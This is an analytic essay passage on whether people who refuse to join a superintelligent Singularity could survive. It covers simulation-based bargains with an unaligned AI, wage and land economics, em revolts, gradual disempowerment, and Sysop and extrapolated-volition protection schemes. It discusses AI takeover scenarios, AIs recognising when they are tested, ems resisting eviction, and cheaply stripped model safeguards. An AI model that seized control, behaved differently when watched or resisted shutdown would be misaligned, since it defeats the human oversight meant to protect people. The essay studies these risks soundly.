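Some people hope that a superintelligence elsewhere could give an AI a reason to spare humans. Suppose that humans in another part of reality built a safe superintelligence, and that it ran many simulations of AIs that had just taken over the Earth. It could reward the simulated AIs that spared people by giving them some of whatever they wanted. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare people too. This is a form of acausal trade, in which the two sides never exchange messages and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Matolcsi (2024) defends the general idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

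This trade is easier to justify because the Earth's daylight is such a small share of what the AI could have. If p is the chance that the AI is in such a simulation, r is the reward and c is what it gives up, both as shares of all it could otherwise have, the deal is worth taking roughly when p × r exceeds c. A one-in-a-million chance of getting a thousandth would justify giving up twice the Earth's daylight (original calculation). It would not justify giving up half the universe. In Soares's example, an AI can keep everything, for a score of 1, or give up half and receive a 1 percent reward, for a score of 0.51.

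Soares objects even to the cheaper version. Somebody has to pay the AI in things it wants, and he asks why simulators would pay it to spare humans when they could as easily pay it to build giant gold obelisks. He adds that surviving humans would struggle to work out which AIs had killed their counterparts elsewhere, so they would have to split their payments among many possible goals. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would have many ways to tell that it was in the real world, and that today's systems can often tell when somebody is testing them.

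The objection about payment seems the most serious, because if p is tiny, many other tiny possibilities could reward the opposite behavior. Soares allows that humans in surviving branches might buy an asteroid's worth of resources for people in many other places, but he calls this "pretty dicey". He thinks the AI would be more likely to sell stored copies of human brains to aliens. The copies might then have a future, but the AI would already have killed the people they came from.

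### Alive without power

Some people who think AIs will probably care a little about humans expect permanent disempowerment, meaning that humans survive with a very small share of the universe and no say over the rest. One participant in a 2025 forum discussion guessed that the chance of extinction was about 20 percent, of humans getting a large share of the universe about 2 percent, and of something like the fates Wei Dai fears perhaps 1 percent, which leaves about 77 percent for disempowerment. His guesses depend on the first advanced AIs having at least slightly humane values, which he expects partly because developers train them on human language and preferences.

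Yudkowsky and Soares think even a "terrarium" of happy humans is unlikely. They would also regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have spread life across the stars. Most non-participants would probably mind losing that future much less than losing the Earth, and some never wanted to settle space.

But disempowered people might not keep the Earth either. The same participant suggested that the way to preserve humanity with the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone at once, so that industry could expand across the planet without delay, and to rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. People who had refused to upload would then be uploaded anyway. By Greenblatt's standard many of them would count as dead, so the 77 percent could include many futures in which humanity survives but the people who chose to stay out do not.

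## An economy in which people are outbid

People could also lose the Earth without anyone taking it from them by force. Suppose the law protects everybody's property, no AI attacks anyone, and every machine does what its owner wants. Non-participants would still die if they could no longer afford to eat. This could happen in three steps:

1. Machines do every job for less than a person needs to live on, so wages fall below subsistence.
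2. Machines can earn more from land and energy than people can, so the machines' owners outbid people for both.
3. People have to live on what they own or what others give them, and anyone who has neither starves.

In this scenario, machines could displace people without weapons if they were profitable enough for their owners to outbid everyone else. Ordinary property law would not prevent this, since it is legal to buy a field and stop growing food on it.

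### Wages below the cost of food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains the first step with a standard formula for an economy's output. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers at every task:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human and artificial), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L. Similarly, a hectare of land rents for cY/W. Investment can produce more AI workers and factories, but not more land.

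Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.35 and c is 0.05, and both workers and capital increase a million-fold. Output then rises about 500,000-fold, the wage halves, and the rent on a hectare rises 500,000-fold (original calculations). If better technology also raised A tenfold, the wage would be five times its starting level. Barnett expects better technology to keep wages up for a while, perhaps many years, but not indefinitely, because physics limits how productive anything can be.

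But better technology raises rents by the same factor as wages, so A cancels out when the wage is divided by the rent. In the example, a day's pay rents only a millionth as much land as before, however good the technology is. Workers might therefore be able to afford gadgets but not the land to grow their food. To keep them fed, technology would have to reduce the amount of land their food requires.

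When all workers are human, wages eventually stop falling because workers starve and the survivors become scarcer. AI workers remove this limit, since they can keep working for a wage that covers only their energy and upkeep. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He stresses that he is forecasting wages, and that people might live comfortably on other income.

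The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. He estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. A large AI chip today performs about 10¹⁵, so if chips rented for $2 an hour and a job needed as much computing as a whole brain, the maximum wage would be between $20 and $2,000 an hour (original calculation). In the model, total wages stay above their level before AGI but shrink towards zero as a share of the economy.

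To prove that wages hold up, Restrepo imagines workers who set up a zone without AGI and carry on producing as before. They would earn as much there as they used to, so the AGI economy must pay them at least that much to keep them. Many non-participants would want to live in such a zone. But Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that wages and rents together would still rise. A higher total helps people who own their fields but not those who rent them.

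Economists disagree about whether machines will ever do every task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if workers remain necessary for even one essential physical task, they can keep a constant share of total income, however large the economy gets. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI work without enough human oversight would produce worthless output that depletes the economy's capital. Both are plausible reasons for wages to last through the early years of automation, but they are much less convincing after a Singularity, when a superintelligence could presumably design better robot hands and check its own work.

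*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) goes further than Barnett and concludes that wages fall to zero as AI capital accumulates. This doesn't seem to follow from the type of formula it uses, in which more AI capital can't make a fixed number of workers less productive if each input has diminishing returns (original derivation). Wages fall when machines take over the workers' role and both need something scarce, such as land.

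None of this is likely to make people starve soon. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, total output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and wages for cognitive work are only 11.5 percent lower. Wages for other work grow faster than they would without AI.

### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labor stopped being worth their food. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had replaced them. Few horses live past 30, so owners could have caused most of this decline by breeding fewer, although they also sent many animals to slaughter.

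The comparison is good evidence that a new technology can make a whole class of workers not worth feeding. But horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. If the animals had owned that land, they could have lived on rent from farmers with tractors, and if they had also been most of the electorate, they could have voted to tax the tractors.

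What happened to horses could therefore happen to people who have only their labor to sell and no political power. Many people would be in that position without help from the state. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Horse numbers have partly recovered, to six or seven million, largely because people enjoy riding them, but very few of the horses that were replaced lived to benefit.

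### The price of a field

Feeding one person takes roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland. If that land receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, covering it with solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would produce an average of 80 kilowatts. In a year, the panels would generate about 700,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about $35,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A wheat crop from the same land would be worth less than $200.

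This arithmetic is illustrative and leaves out the cost of equipment, which has kept solar farms from replacing wheat. Covering the whole field would take panels with a peak output of 400 kilowatts. At $1 per watt, paid off over 25 years at 7 percent interest, they would cost about $34,000 a year, leaving less than $1,000 for the land. If robots made panels for a tenth of the price and demand kept electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an energy company could pay more than $30,000 a year for the field. A farmer could match that only by charging more than 150 times as much for wheat.

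The result changes a lot if energy gets cheaper or food takes less land. The second column of amounts in the table is calculated for farms that need a tenth as much land. The third is calculated for factories that use 1 kilowatt of electricity to make one person's food, for instance by feeding microbes. Generating that electricity would take 25 square meters of solar panels.

| Price of electricity | 0.2 hectares per person | 0.02 hectares per person | 25 square meters per person |
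|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | $35,000 a year | $3,500 | $440 |
| 1 cent | $7,000 | $700 | $88 |
| 0.1 cents | $700 | $70 | $9 |

These figures are the value of the electricity the land could produce, before equipment costs. A superintelligence would probably make energy cheap and food production efficient, which would move people towards the bottom right of the table. But energy might stay expensive because of how much the superintelligence could earn by using it. The field's 80 kilowatts would run 80 large AI chips, which would bring in about $1.4 million a year at $2 an hour each. At present, most of that money pays for the chips. If chips became very cheap to make while power stayed scarce, competition would shift more of the money to whoever owned the power and the land.

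Land is cheap for now, and a non-participant who bought enough of it before prices rose would not need to outbid anyone later. Trammell points out that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. At that rate, half an acre, or 0.2 hectares, costs about $500. Montana pasture would feed far fewer people per acre than good cropland, but even 20 times as much would cost only about $10,000.

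People who grow potatoes on their own land would still have to pay property tax. If their 0.2 hectares came to earn $30,000 a year, the land might sell for $600,000, and a 1 percent tax would be $6,000 a year, far more than the crop is worth at today's prices. Trammell sees good reasons to tax land more heavily than other capital, since the owner can't move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply, but a heavier tax would be even harder for these people to pay.

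People who stay out could afford food much more easily if the government shared the revenue from land equally. There are about 1.6 hectares of land per person outside Antarctica, eight times as much as it takes to feed one. If all land earned the same rent, an equal share of the total would be eight times the rent on the land needed to feed one person, no matter how high rents rose (original calculation). Even if farmland earned several times the average, people could still afford enough of it to feed themselves. Rising land prices, which are dangerous to people without a claim on land, would therefore make everybody with an equal share richer.

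### Living on investments

In a 1994 essay, Hanson described an economy run by uploaded minds, called brain emulations or "ems", which companies copy until wages barely cover the cost of the hardware the ems run on. Biological humans could live on their investments instead. In a 2008 comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson says that anyone able to save some capital "would benefit enormously" from letting such an economy grow without restraint.

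In the 1990s, the roboticist Moravec proposed a version that relied on taxes. Robot companies would do all the work, and people would tax them and live on the proceeds. This would also help people who had never saved anything. But the companies might move to avoid the tax, and Trammell expects new technology to let large amounts of capital operate at sea or in space, outside any country's reach.

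*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) combines the two ideas. They expect even small investments to be enough for a comfortable retirement, and they note that rich countries' social spending has risen from less than 10 percent of output in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent. They cite Qatar as a model, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They admit that people without capital might starve, but consider the risk small in rich democracies. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, and ends with a job advertisement for engineers.

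Social spending has grown over a century in which workers were also voters, taxpayers and soldiers, so the trend is weaker evidence about a time when people still vote but no longer work, pay taxes or fight. Qatar is also an odd example. Much of its wealth comes from gas, and its citizens control the government and the army. If machines did all the work, they would presumably run much of both.

Human investors could also lose their share of the economy without any use of force. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats had most of the capital and great political power. Within about two centuries they lost their dominance, often peacefully, because most of the growth was in factories, railroads and other new businesses that other people owned. Human investors might similarly miss out on whatever grows fastest after a takeoff. If AIs could own property, some of the new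 fortunes would belong to them.

People can have a shrinking share of the economy without becoming poorer, just as many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did. But people compete with everyone else for land, so how much they can buy depends more on their share of the economy than on their wealth in dollars. Growing food for 8 billion people takes about 12 percent of the world's land. If landowners received 5 percent of all income, which is about what natural resources earn today, renting that land would take only 0.6 percent of world income. Trammell expects the share of income going to natural resources to approach 100 percent if machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and factories. People would then need about 12 percent of world income to keep their farmland.

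Solar panels could cover every continent after about eight doublings of today's energy use. If people owned everything at the start, they would fall below 12 percent of world income by then only if they lost more than about 23 percent of their remaining share in each doubling. Growth in space would then make it easier for them to afford the sunlight that falls on the world's cropland, which is only about 8 trillionths of the Sun's output. In an economy that used the whole output and paid the same price for energy everywhere, people could afford that sunlight unless they lost more than about 44 percent of their remaining share in each of about 44 doublings (original calculations).

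Losses that large are possible if nearly all growth happens in new companies that people don't own. A loss of only 1 or 2 percent per doubling would not starve humanity as a whole. The danger is greatest while machines are filling the Earth and haven't yet built much in space.

Some people could do much worse than the average. Once wages are negligible, a family that loses its capital has no way to earn it back. Trammell says that heirs who squander a fortune could never recover, and neither could their own heirs. If each family had a 1 percent chance of ruin every year, only 37 percent would still have their capital after a century (original calculation). Some non-participants might refuse on principle to own shares in AI companies, which could leave them with little besides their land.

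### Would the workers respect property?

Hanson's investors can live on their capital only if the ems let them keep it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, doubted that they would. In his post *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, he imagined a Google data center that runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all trained in one programming language. A new language makes their skill obsolete, and ems called Bobs do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to evict them, which would kill them.

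Shulman asked whether millions of capable, close-knit minds would accept this peacefully. Most other ems could expect the same fate soon, so the Alices would have many potential allies, perhaps including the ems that staffed the army. Investors would probably lose their property unless someone could make the ems obey even when obedience meant death. But Shulman argued that anyone with that much control over ems could also use them to take over the world.

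Hanson replied that societies have often accepted slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of unproductive old people without becoming totalitarian. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well", he wrote. Lenders could fit hardware with tracking devices, train copies of the same mind in different skills so that they didn't all become obsolete together, or reject ems that had rebelled in simulated tests. They might also promise obsolete ems retirement in a slow, cheap virtual world. Hanson thought repossessing an em's hardware, as lenders repossess cars today, was nowhere near enough to produce a world dictatorship.

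Hanson's best answer is the promise of retirement. An em that ran at a thousandth of normal speed would need only about a thousandth of the computing power, so investors could keep the peace at little cost. But Hanson also said that societies able to avoid such promises would have a substantial competitive advantage. His historical examples are little comfort to non-participants, because non-participants would be the unproductive ones. Joining the Singularity would not protect anybody from being outbid either, because an upload with outdated skills could lose its hardware sooner than a farmer lost a field.

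Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An Alice in such a group might accept eviction and so have one less motive to revolt. But such a disciplined group would also be very good at seizing property if it decided to. AIs that never minded being shut down would lack the Alices' motive, so Shulman's original argument is strongest for economies of copied humans.

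### Governments that don't need their people

Unlike horses, people can vote, but their votes may have less influence once nobody needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers can strike, consumers can shop elsewhere, and governments depend on taxes from people's wages. In the United States, wages and other pay for labor are about 60 percent of output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI replaced the workers, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to listen to citizens.

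Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster companies that didn't. The successful companies could then use their money to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder to pass laws that protected people. None of this requires a sudden takeover or a conspiracy among machines. On the Extropians list, Witham expected markets to help people who fell behind, and Hughes doubted it. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to Hughes, though in their account the rich need not intend to harm anyone.

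"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains they rely on. For example, a farmer who owned his land could still go hungry if nobody made spare parts for his tractor.

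Relative disempowerment seems very likely if machines do all the work and own or manage most of the capital. Disempowerment becomes absolute only if people's share of income no longer covers the land and energy they need, or if somebody takes their property away. That could take a long time, and people would probably notice rising food prices well before they starved. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because those who benefit from AI would by then influence the governments people turned to for help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Hungry crowds might well interrupt that progress, at least while they were still able to shut down power stations.

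Trammell suggests that people could keep political power after their work had lost its value, through their ability to cause destruction. But that ability would also give a superintelligence a reason to disarm them, and perhaps to kill them. A legal right to land and income would be safer for non-participants, provided that something strong enough to enforce it kept doing so after they no longer could.

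## A Singularity built to protect those who stay out

People with a legal right to their land would still need someone strong enough to enforce it against superintelligent neighbors. Several writers who hoped for a Singularity have suggested a superintelligence for that job. Vinge's story of the "stay-behinds" had already refuted the claim that every Singularity must eliminate non-participants, but he said only that they would be treated benignly. Later proposals describe what would protect them, so readers can see where the protection might fail.

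### Joy, growth and choice

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, looked for a goal that could guide a mind as it repeatedly redesigned itself. He began with happiness, but worried that a superintelligence with only that aim might fill the universe with a single wave of bliss and leave no room for thought. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Happiness and growth would still give humans little protection, because a superintelligence could painlessly replace them with happier and more productive minds. His final version added choice. He called it Voluntary Joyous Growth and stated it as "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

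The third aim, choice, gives people's refusals some weight, even if their matter and energy would produce more joy elsewhere. A superintelligence with only a vague fondness for humanity might still replace existing people with an edited version it liked better. Most people would object to that, and a superintelligence that valued choice would have to take their objection into account.

But it would weigh choice against the other two aims. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more joy and growth overall. Farmers might well lose out if their land could be used to run a billion blissful uploads. Goertzel considered a stricter version that puts choice first and uses joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but he preferred the looser one. The stricter version wouldn't help these farmers either, because they are in a conflict.

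Goertzel also outlined a variant that would make "every possible effort" to let people go on living on Earth as they do now. He thought it would meet less opposition and so be more likely to happen. But he doubted that anyone could guarantee the result, which left three options: lie about the guarantee, go ahead against most people's will, or persuade people that the risk was worth taking, which was the option he chose. His principle is a coherent counterexample to the claim that any Singularity would have to eliminate non-participants, since a superintelligence that followed it could easily spare the Earth. However, the principle requires only an effort to protect them.

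His other proposal, nicknamed "AI Big Brother", would keep people safer by preventing a Singularity. A stable AI, somewhat smarter than humans and with no drive to improve itself, would stop anyone from building something more powerful. People might live in small city-states, each with its own way of life. This would be a counterexample only if the AI later allowed a Singularity and went on protecting those who declined it.

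### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in software communities called polises, and a few biological humans remain on Earth. Yudkowsky could not see why everyone in the book was so peaceful. He argued that if each new superintelligence founded its own polis, most might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor and consume everybody who wasn't behind another superintelligence's defenses. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. But if defenses were perfect, nobody could stop a polis whose rulers tortured their own inhabitants.

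Yudkowsky thought a friendly superintelligence would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled until they tried to harm someone. If a man tried to turn his share into a laser aimed at your house, he would get something like a computer's "illegal operation" error. Communities could set their own rules in addition. The Sysop would also keep a presence on Earth, which he hoped would be unobtrusive, to stop anyone there from assimilating the other residents or building an AI in order to torment it.

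Everyone alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, stay on Earth, or stay for a while and think about it. Yudkowsky called people who remain human when they have other options "pedestrians." He wrote that they are slow but have rights, and "You can't just run them over."

He suggested that it would be fair to leave them the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the solar system's mass. This test is easy to pass. The Earth has about 3 millionths of the mass, and the Sun has nearly all the rest, so 18,000 of the six billion people alive in 2001 would have been enough. Counting only the planets, the number needed would have been about 13 million (original calculations). If half of humanity stayed, the Earth would be far less than their proportional share.

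This is a more complete counterexample than Vinge's. A superintelligence is in charge, other people become posthuman, and those who decline go on living under protection. The Earth's daylight could take as little as half a billionth of the Sun's output, so the plan doesn't depend on unlimited resources. In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers would give the AI its moral aims rather than build it to be a Sysop, and it would become one only if it predicted that the result would be good.

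### What humanity would want if it knew more

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a new account of those aims. The AI would first work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it contains one. Because the diamond is in box B, Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is for box B, even though he decided on box A.

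This could help or harm non-participants. Suppose a woman refuses to upload because she believes the copy would not be her. If she is right, the AI has good reason to respect her refusal. But if it predicts that she would change her mind after learning more, it might treat her refusal as a mistake like Fred's about the boxes.

Yudkowsky first proposed rules that would have made forced uploading less likely. The AI would need much stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, and would be especially wary of acting on wishes that people's present selves could not understand. But while he was still writing the essay, he changed these rules to an option that humanity might adopt later. He listed the possibility that everyone would be "uploaded whether they like it or not" among the things that might horrify people about a good future.

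He promised so little because, if the programmers fixed the rules at the start and got them wrong, the mistake might be permanent. For the same reason, he rejected a design that simply gave each individual their own wish, arguing that people could move from a collective decision to individual ones but not back. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

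A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a confused preference held by 60 percent, so agreement would not mean a simple majority vote. But 18,000 pedestrians would have been 0.0003 percent of humanity, so they would depend on many other people wanting them left alone. That seems likely, given how widely people object to forced medical treatment, but it is a prediction about human opinion, whereas the Sysop scenario included the choice to stay.

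### Kurzweil's unenhanced humans

In the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that before the middle of this century, technology would be growing so fast that it would seem to rupture history, at least to "unenhanced biological humanity". He therefore expected unenhanced people to still be around to see it. He described the Singularity as a merger of human thinking with technology, so the most powerful minds would be partly human.

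A merger gives non-participants some hope, because newly enhanced people would have unenhanced parents and friends and would presumably want to protect them. It is much less clear whether they would still care after a thousand years of further changes. Enhanced people might also be too weak to help. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that teams of human grandmasters and chess programs beat programs alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but that the human now adds nothing. If merged minds fell behind pure AIs in the same way, unenhanced people would need protection from minds that had never been human.

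In Alexander's own optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy, while most humans don't. The humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot partners to real relationships. He thinks AIs that respected people's rights to life, liberty and property would be acceptable successors, but that they won't appear by default.

### Dividing up space

Yudkowsky saw a difficulty with his early plan to divide space into six-billionth shares, because uploads can copy themselves very quickly. An upload that doubled its numbers every hour would outnumber today's humanity in 33 hours (original calculation), so dividing space again for every newcomer would soon leave everyone with almost nothing. He suggested dividing the solar system once, among the people alive at the time, and requiring anyone who created a new mind to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy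 or computing power. This rule would protect those who reproduce slowly, including everyone who stayed human.

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* (2025), the Chinese superintelligence agrees to take a share of space and leave the Earth to the American side. A similar bargain would be much harder to keep without the chips that hold both AIs to their treaty, or with thousands of parties instead of two.

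A deed to the Earth would have to include a right to all the sunlight that reaches the planet, as well as a border around it. Otherwise, whoever owned the space between the Earth and the Sun could darken every field without crossing the border. English law grants a similar right on a small scale, letting owners stop a neighbor from building in front of windows that have had daylight for 20 years.

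### What a guarantee must cover

A guarantee that kept non-participants alive and free to change their minds would have to cover at least five things:

- **Habitat and climate.** People need farmland, water and air, on terms they can still afford when land rents rise. Industry on Earth would also need a limit on the heat it releases.
- **Sunlight.** Somebody has to keep the light coming and direct the swarm's waste heat elsewhere for as long as people live here.
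- **Safety from every posthuman party.** A promise from the strongest superintelligence is of little use if a weaker one can still poison the atmosphere. The guarantor would also have to watch the reserve itself, in case a resident built a dangerous AI there.
- **Freedom to join later.** If the solar system's matter has all gone to other owners, a person who changes her mind after 50 years may have nowhere to run as an upload. The guarantor could hold a share for her, and for children born after the division.
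- **Stability.** The promise has to survive every change that the guarantor makes to its own mind.

The Sysop scenario addresses most of the list, though Yudkowsky doesn't settle whether someone who stayed behind would keep a share to use later. The items can also conflict. To keep the reserve safe, the guarantor would have to restrict what residents could build, so even people who wanted nothing to do with superintelligence would live under its supervision.

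### Ten thousand promises

Suppose that every posthuman power sincerely promises to leave the Earth alone, and nobody enforces the promise. If there are N powers and each independently has a chance p of breaking it, the chance that all of them keep it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

With 10,000 powers and a p of 0.1 percent, the chance that nobody breaks the promise is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, even though each power is 99.9 percent reliable. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of powers.

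| Number of powers | Chance that all keep the promise, if p is 0.1 percent | Highest p that gives a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 | 99 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 37 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.005 percent | 0.0001 percent |

Having fewer powers greatly reduces the risk of a breach, but the risk also grows with time. If each power has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach in any one year, ten powers over a thousand years are as likely to produce a breach as 10,000 powers in a single year. Even a single guarantor would have only a 37 percent chance of going a thousand years without one.

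The powers may not be independent. If they were all copies of one very reliable mind, they might all keep the promise, but a flaw in its design would affect them all. A p of 0.1 percent may also be far too optimistic. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that whatever safety measures are possible for AI models that design viruses, many military organizations and companies will build versions without them. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed such restrictions from an openly released language model for a few hundred dollars. Superintelligences may not behave like humans under competitive pressure, but the example shows how easily one party's restraint can become irrelevant.

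With enforcement, one breach no longer has to be fatal. Among 10,000 powers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the promise, about ten will break it. If the others defend the Earth, and an attack succeeds only when at least 20 powers join it, the chance of disaster falls to about 0.3 percent. If an attack needs 30, the chance is about one in 4 million (original calculations). So having more powers increases the danger when any one of them can destroy the Earth, but can reduce it when the majority can stop an attacker.

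This requires an effective defense, and Yudkowsky thought the contest between the best possible weapons and the best possible defenses "could go either way". If the weapons are stronger, the defenders have to stop an attack before it starts, either by watching every power or, as with the Sysop, by controlling what anyone can build.

### Who controls the protector?

An enforcer strong enough to restrain every posthuman could also do what it liked to everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that people fear concentrated power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, which an AI would not have unless somebody put it there. That addresses the fear of abuse, but an AI without any lust for power could still take the Earth because it had a use for it, as Omohundro's chess robot might. Yudkowsky said that his answer depended on power corrupting only humans, and that if no single entity could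 be trusted, a friendly AI should favor several independent civilizations. According to the table, ten powers that could all check one another would be a reasonable compromise if each was 99.9 percent reliable.

Who builds a superintelligence also matters, particularly to non-participants, because its builders are unlikely to be people who plan to live without it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), considered leaving out the political process a fundamental error. Yudkowsky's later design is meant to give the programmers no more say than anyone else, but he admitted that they would still choose the starting point, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Goertzel didn't want a tiny team to choose the AI's principles either, though he was not sure that an American-style democratic process was the best alternative.

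Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a superintelligence any of these aims. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Similarly, an AI trained to protect a human reserve might keep the residents sedated. Even a correct aim would have to last. The Singularity Institute, which published both of Yudkowsky's designs, wanted an AI's motivations to stay stable while it improves itself. It pointed out that an AI might change its own code a million times, and that none of the changes could be catastrophic. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, each change could carry a risk of no more than about one in 100 million (original calculation).

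One reply is that minds tend to protect their own goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A superintelligence that wanted to protect non-participants would likewise refuse to remove that wish. This is a good reason to expect that it would rarely change its goals on purpose, but it could still change them by mistake. Goertzel suspected that a specific rule such as "Be nice to humans" would not survive repeated redesign, whereas abstract principles like choice and growth might. He had no experiments to support this, and called for some on simpler self-modifying systems. If he is right, the principles most likely to last are also the ones that give non-participants the least assurance of protection.

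These difficulties don't show that a Singularity must eliminate the humans who stay out, because a plan that could protect them disproves that claim even if it is hard to carry out. They do support the claim that elimination is the default, since someone has to overcome all of them before a less careful project produces a Singularity.

Even a reliable guarantor would leave people dependent on it. Defenders can answer that everybody already depends on others, including the governments that control nuclear weapons. But those governments also need their citizens, and a superintelligence would not. People could protect themselves from small failures by keeping their own farms, tools and power stations. To defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence, however, they would have to create another one, which would mean giving up much of what they had stayed out for.

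### Is staying out a free choice?

Yudkowsky's word "pedestrian" suggests a problem that he didn't discuss. In a city built for cars, drivers may respect every pedestrian's rights, yet someone without a car may be unable to reach a shop or a job. Likewise, a superintelligence could forbid all violence against non-participants but still leave them in an economy where they couldn't earn a living. Few people would call uploading a free choice if the alternative were going hungry.

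An income for everyone would remove the worst of this pressure. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that once machines replace most human work, countries will need to pay everyone a "general social wage" out of what the machines produce. An equal share of land revenue could also provide this income. With either, people who stayed out could live at least as well as they do today, even if their neighbors became a million times richer. Being much poorer than others doesn't by itself make a choice unfree, as some religious communities show by living without modern technology in rich countries.

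Powerlessness is harder to fix, because a person with a secure income but no influence over the guarantor can't object when it changes the terms. The reserve's residents could have a veto over changes that affected them, but it would work only as long as the guarantor honored it. A superintelligence that wanted everyone to upload might also talk them into it, and its honest arguments might be impossible to tell from manipulative ones. A guarantee could forbid recruitment inside the reserve, but this would also keep people from hearing good reasons to leave.

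Even if nobody pressured people to upload, fear of dying from old age would push them towards it. The superintelligence could reduce that pressure by offering ordinary medical treatment that let people live much longer in their own bodies, although some would count such treatment as joining the Singularity. Children born in the reserve would not have chosen to live there. To have a real choice as adults, they would need enough education to understand what their parents had refused, and a share of the solar system still set aside for them.
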